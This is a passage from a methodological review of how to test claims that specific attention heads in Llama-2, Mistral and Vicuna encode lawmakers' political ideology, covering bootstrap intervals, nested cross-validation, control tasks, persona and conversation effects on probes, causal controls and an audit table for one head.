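Six of the top ten heads differ between Llama-2 and Vicuna, but the scores are so close that these heads may not have changed their function. Correlating the two models' scores for all heads within each layer would be a better measure of how much fine-tuning changed. The correlation should be clearly positive for these two models and close to zero for Llama-2 and Mistral.

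To find corresponding heads in separately trained models, researchers have to compare what the heads do rather than their index numbers. For example, they could check whether a head in Mistral and one in Llama-2 both attend to the end of a lawmaker's name, and whether removing each has the same effect.

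## How to check a claim about a particular head or layer

The easiest checks on a head need only its recorded activations, so a researcher would start with those and leave experiments that change the model until last. Most published head maps have been tested with only the first one or two checks.

### Sampling error

In the ranking by Kim and colleagues, Llama-2's best head (layer 15, head 18) leads the tenth-best by only 0.0165. The usual approximation for the standard error of a correlation shows how much a score depends on which lawmakers are in the test, here for one half of 276 lawmakers:

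$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1-0.854^2}{\sqrt{275}} \approx 0.016$$

Averaging the two halves divides this by √2, which gives 0.012. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it only roughly applies to Spearman's ρ. Sampling error matters even though the 552 names are the whole of one Congress and not a random sample, because the claim is about what the head does with politicians in general.

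If the two heads' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.017, as large as the gap itself. But both heads face the same lawmakers. Ocasio-Cortez's misleading score, for example, counts against every probe that places her on the far left, and errors of this kind cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2c\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

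Here $c$ is the correlation between the two heads' sampling errors. The best heads seem to share about three quarters of their error variance, so we estimate that $c$ is about 0.77 and the standard error of the difference is about 0.008. The first head is then about two standard errors above the tenth, but only about one above the second.

A paired bootstrap would replace this estimate with a measurement. The researcher draws 276 lawmakers at random from one test half, allowing repeats. They calculate ρ for both heads on that draw and subtract one from the other. They then do the same for the other half, average the two differences, and repeat the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages is a 95% confidence interval for the gap. If the researcher calculated ρ for all 1,024 heads on every draw, the bootstrap would also show how often head 18 ranks first.

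The researcher has to draw the bootstrap samples after training, because resampling the lawmakers before splitting them could put copies of one person in both the training and the test half. The bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it leaves out the effect of training on different people. Repeating the experiment with 100 new random splits would measure that effect.

Frank's study of censored topics used paired intervals. Removing L17.H17 changed the contribution of L22.H7 by −0.028, with an interval from −0.037 to −0.020. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji gives an interval for any head.

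### Choosing a head and scoring it on different data

The best of 1,024 head scores is high partly by luck, and shuffling the labels shows how high a score luck alone can produce. When the labels have no relation to the activations, a correlation over 276 people has a standard error of about 0.060, or 0.043 after averaging two halves. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve is typically 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so we would expect the best head to score about 3.2 × 0.043, or 0.14. Kim and colleagues published shuffled-label scores of 0.152 for Llama-2, 0.140 for Mistral and 0.156 for Vicuna. We estimate that this maximum varies by about 0.015 from one shuffle to the next, so all three scores are close to what we would expect by chance.

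Luck of this size can't produce a score of 0.854, but it can affect which of several good heads ranks first. If 32 heads were equally good, we estimate that the error they don't share would still make the top-scoring one score about 0.009 more than the tenth. More than half of the published gap could therefore be luck.

Nested cross-validation removes this advantage by keeping some lawmakers out of the choice:

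1. Set aside one fifth of the lawmakers.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the rest for every head and every penalty λ, and pick the best combination.
3. Train that one probe on all the remaining lawmakers and score it on the fifth set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other fifths, and average the five scores.

The average is a fair estimate of how well the chosen head does on new people. If head 18 is chosen all five times, the claim about that head is much stronger than if five different heads are chosen. Kim and colleagues chose both the head and λ using the same two-fold scores they reported.

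Choosing a head on one set of data and scoring it on another can lower its score substantially, as Robbani found when measuring how well heads in Mistral-7B match survey answers. For groups defined by race and party, the best head's score fell from 0.61 to between 0.41 and 0.52. For age and party, it fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. The best head also varied across 200 random splits of the data. For religion and party, the head that ranked first most often did so in 87 splits. For race and religion, no head ranked first in more than 22, so naming a single best head for those groups would mean little.

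The drop should be much smaller for lawmakers. Some of Robbani's comparisons include only 18 groups, and the best head on shuffled data could score above 0.34, compared with about 0.15 in the lawmaker study. We expect head 18's score to fall by about 0.01 at most. The problem doesn't arise for the news outlets, because Kim and colleagues had already chosen their 32 heads using lawmakers.

### How much other heads know

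A head can have the highest score without having information that the others lack. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the best heads, with these results:

| Heads averaged | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| 32 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| 96 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.879 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

Averaged together, half of all the heads (512) do almost as well as the best single head in Llama-2 and slightly better in Vicuna. The top 32 are only 6% of the 512, so most of that average comes from heads that don't stand out on a map. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that political information is mainly in one head, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that head 18 is one of several hundred places where a probe can find it. The table would be more useful if it also included the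 average for heads 33 to 512.

If a researcher removed head 18 and trained new probes on later layers, those probes would probably score only slightly lower. Head 26 in layer 14 scores 0.839, and its output enters the residual stream before layer 15 begins, so information about lawmakers would still be available to later layers without head 18.

Setting a head's output to zero can push the model into a state that never occurs normally. Replacing the output with its average over all 552 prompts disrupts the model less, because it keeps whatever the prompts have in common and removes only the differences between lawmakers. The researcher needs to retrain the probes after the removal, since an old probe may fail merely because the information has moved to a slightly different direction.

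If removing one head has no effect, the next step is to remove the best 2, 4, 8 and so on, retraining each time, and compare the results with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The number of heads that must be removed before the later scores drop sharply would describe where the information comes from better than the name of the top head.

### Control tasks and selectivity

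A probe can also score well by learning the labels itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adjective. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label.

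Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its higher control accuracy shows that it can memorise more than the linear probe, although the two did almost equally well on the real task.

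Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A half-point difference in accuracy between two layers or heads may therefore come from how easily a probe can recognise the inputs.

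For lawmakers, using the shuffled scores as a control task and subtracting them gives a selectivity of about 0.70. The control score is bound to be low, though, because each name appears only once, so memorising the training names would not help a probe on the test names. A control task is more useful for tweets, where authors appear many times. A researcher could toss a coin to assign each author a party, label all of that author's tweets with it, and retrain Tam's layer-18 probe. Any AUC clearly above 0.5 on held-out tweets would come from recognising authors.

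*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is quite unlike real language. A high control score for the tweets would show that the probe can recognise authors, but it would not show that the real probe relies on this. It would be a reason to split the data by author and see how far the real score falls.

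A more targeted control preserves the link between the labels and one suspected shortcut while removing all others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another prompt would let the model solve a task. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUC on average. Shuffling lawmakers' scores only within each party is the same kind of control, with party as the suspected shortcut.

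A probe that detects only party would still have high selectivity, because it would predict real ideology scores far better than randomly shuffled ones. But it could not tell a moderate Democrat from a radical one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which goes too far for ideology.

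Another useful baseline uses the text alone, without the model. The prompts in Robbani's study differ only in words such as "Democrat" or "30–49", and similar words tend to describe groups with similar opinions. Robbani used a small text encoder to measure the similarity of the words, then removed its influence. For education and income, the score of one general-purpose head fell from 0.67 to 0.35, but in five of the six types of group it stayed between 0.35 and 0.59. For lawmakers, the baseline should use the letters of the names, or the names' typical ethnicity and gender, because a text encoder may already contain information about politicians such as Ted Cruz.

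### Splits by person, author and topic

Held-out data can only test whether a probe generalizes to things that were missing from its training data, such as new people. In the lawmaker study, each person appears once, so a random split keeps people separate. A study that pooled several Congresses would need to put all of a person's entries in the same part of the split.

A bootstrap over tweets should resample authors and keep all of each author's tweets. Resampling individual tweets would produce confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

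Tam reports, as a sign of stability, that probe directions from different cross-validation folds had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 or more from layer 14 onwards. But in five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their tweets, and with a random split they also share nearly all of their authors. Training two probes on separate halves of the authors would allow a stricter comparison. If their directions still had a similarity near 0.90, the direction would not depend on particular people.

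A probe should also be tested on topics it wasn't trained on. It could learn that tweets about border security usually come from Republicans and tweets about voting rights from Democrats, without detecting a position on either. Training on every topic except immigration and testing on immigration would remove this shortcut, as Frank's held-out categories did for censored subjects.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran this test on probes that predict which tasks a model prefers. Leaving out a whole topic lowered the correlation from 0.867 to 0.834 in Gemma-3-27B and from 0.943 to 0.872 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The small drops suggest that the probes learned something more general than topic. For lawmakers, the closest equivalent is to leave out one state at a time, so that a probe can't score well by linking a state to the party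 that usually wins there.

### Changes of wording, persona and conversation

Kim and colleagues trained and tested their lawmaker probes with a single prompt. Robbani used four versions, including a first-person statement and a question with an answer, and found that some results depended heavily on the version used. The best head for race and religion scored 0.45 with one version and 0.16 with another, while scores for age and party hardly changed. To check head 18, a researcher could train its probe on "In 2019, [NAME] said that" and apply it, without retraining, to prompts such as "[NAME] told reporters that".

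The model's assigned role can matter more than the wording. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (*Persona Perspectives*, November 2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They then measured where about 9,500 common words lay along two directions in layer 24, one from liberal to conservative and one from good to bad. With no persona, the two measures were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side (0.75). Under the conservative persona, words on the conservative side did (0.79).

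Those directions were different for each persona because the researchers rebuilt them every time. In a second experiment, they used the same probes for every persona. They trained these probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them to disputed ones. The three morality probes gave conservative positions a median probability of being acceptable of 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. Accuracy on ordinary statements stayed high for all but one probe, so a standard test set would not have revealed this shift.

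Nobody has repeated this with a probe for lawmakers' ideology. It would take one extra line at the start of each of the 552 prompts. If every prediction moved by the same amount, ρ would stay at 0.854 but the zero point would change, which matters to anyone using the probe to label a text liberal or conservative. If the order of the lawmakers changed, the probe would be measuring something that depends on the role. Kozlowski and colleagues found that representations consistent with the persona form after the halfway point of the model. Head 18 in layer 15 of 32 is just before that point. Vicuna's best head is in layer 24, so the persona could affect it more.

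A probe's readings can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe in Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers. After a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day", the probe scored false answers as true. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a more robust direction. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the new probe's readings still reversed for questions about that subject but stayed roughly stable for general science questions. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, the readings switched back and forth with the role.

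Fictional stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part. The change was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and slight in one with 4 billion, so a model the size of Llama-2-7B may be less affected. This is uncertain because the persona effects in *Persona Perspectives* were similar across eight models, including one with 4 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a steering result from a single short prompt may not hold ten messages later.

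A probe's reading can change because the model's preferences have changed, even if the probe still works. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a model's preferences in its default role as a helpful assistant, then gave the model an evil persona. The two roles' preferences had a correlation of −0.146, so a probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would have predicted the evil persona's poorly. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.243. The transfer was weak, but it suggests that the probe's direction partly tracks what the current persona prefers.

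For a political probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what should stay the same. If head 18 retrieves facts about lawmakers, its reading for Elizabeth Warren should stay equally liberal when the model adopts a conservative persona, but if it tracks the persona's viewpoint, the reading should move to the right.

### Causal tests with fair controls

The checks so far test what a probe can detect. To find out whether the model uses a head, a researcher has to change the head and compare the effect with that of a suitable alternative.

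Before testing a single head, it helps to measure the largest effect it could be expected to have. Robbani replaced the whole description of a demographic group in the prompt and found that Mistral-7B's predicted survey answers moved by less than 2% of their average error. If changing the entire identity does so little, changing one head can't be expected to do much. For lawmakers, the equivalent test is to replace "Elizabeth Warren" with "Ted Cruz" and have raters compare the slant of the resulting statements. The effect of copying head 18's activation from one prompt into the other can then be reported as a share of that difference.

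Robbani's results show that a head can score well without moving the model's answers in the right direction. The head that best matched the survey data overall never moved the answers significantly in that direction when Robbani copied its activation alone. For race and religion, it moved them the wrong way and did worse than random heads in all 12 pairs of groups. Copying all 32 heads of its layer had a clear effect for groups defined by race and ideology (p = 0.002), although the match with survey data was among the weakest for those groups.

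The first control is to compare the head with random heads, and the number of random heads limits how strong the evidence can be. If a head has a larger effect than ten random heads, as in Frank's removal test, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 11, or 9%. Comparing head 18 with the other 31 heads in layer 15 would lower this to 1 in 32, or 3%. That test would also be harder to pass, because heads 2 and 9 in the same layer are among Llama-2's ten best.

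The second control is to steer the same head equally far along a random direction. When Gilg and colleagues tried this on Gemma-3-27B, random directions had no effect, while steering along their preference direction changed how often the model chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. For lawmakers, probes trained on shuffled scores would be a convenient source of random directions, because they are fitted to the same activations with the same penalty as the real probes. Their coefficient vectors would need to be rescaled to the same length as the real ones, since adding a longer vector changes the activations more.

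When comparing groups of heads, it matters that the groups are the same size. In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) compared several ways of choosing heads, each time selecting 3% of the total, or 32 heads in Llama-2-7B. Their own method chooses heads by training instead of probing. It learns a scaling factor for every head that makes the model better at a task, keeps the heads with the largest factors, and then trains a vector to add to each of them. To test the effect of the choice alone, they also trained such vectors for heads selected in other ways.

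| Heads in Llama-2-7B chosen by | TruthfulQA | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| Probe accuracy | 57.1% | 72.5% |
| Training | 58.1% | 73.7% |

On this evidence, probes are a reasonable way to choose heads, and training is slightly better. But random heads do surprisingly well. We calculate that the average on the same three tasks is 37.3% without any intervention, so random heads achieve about 87% of the best selection's gain. A study that showed only the last row would make the choice of heads look far more important than it is. The political steering experiments also have no row for random heads.

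Yin and colleagues also tested heads chosen for one task on a different task. On TruthfulQA, heads chosen for a test of edited facts reached 45.8% and heads chosen for family relationships reached 47.1%, about the same as random heads. On the family relationships task, however, heads chosen for other tasks could do as well as those chosen for it. A political version of this test would choose one set of heads for lawmakers' ideology and another for an unrelated trait such as age, then use each set to steer the model towards conservative text. If both sets worked equally well, the heads would be good places to intervene but not specifically political.

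Training can also select different heads each time it is run. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learned a number between 0 and 1 to scale each head's output, and repeated the procedure from ten random starting points. On a syntax task in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads helped in at least one run, but only 1.4% helped in all ten. They conclude that models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. The share of runs that select head 18 would therefore be better evidence of its importance than a list from a single run.

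### An audit of "layer 15, head 18 encodes ideology"

The table applies these checks to head 18, the best head in Llama-2. If a published result covers a group of heads rather than head 18 alone, the check counts as not run.

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the scores of new lawmakers | ρ of 0.854 | Passed |
| Beats shuffled scores | 0.854 against 0.152 for the best head | Passed |
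| Beats party membership alone | 0.854 against about 0.866 | Failed |
| Holds most of the information | 512 heads together reach 0.848 | Failed |
| Ranks members within each party | We estimate a correlation of at least 0.42 | Never run |
| Beats other heads in a paired bootstrap | Lead of 0.0092 over the second head | Never run |
| Keeps its lead when chosen on other lawmakers | We expect a loss of about 0.01 at most | Never run |
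| Predicts the slant of news outlets | 0.798 for the average of 32 heads | Never run |
| Gives the same ranking with new wording | One prompt for all lawmakers | Never run |
| Gives the same ranking under a persona or late in a conversation | Large shifts for other concepts and models | Never run |
| Changes the slant of text when steered | Worked for groups of 16 to 96 heads | Never run |
| Has more effect than random heads or directions | No such control in the steering study | Never run |
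| Affects later probes or the text when removed | No removal experiment | Never run |

Ranking within parties, the paired bootstrap and separate selection require no prompts beyond the original 552. Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so another researcher could run all three checks on recorded activations. The ranking within parties should come first. If head 18 ranked politicians within each party at random, the claim would be about party, and the later tests would need party labels and different prompts.
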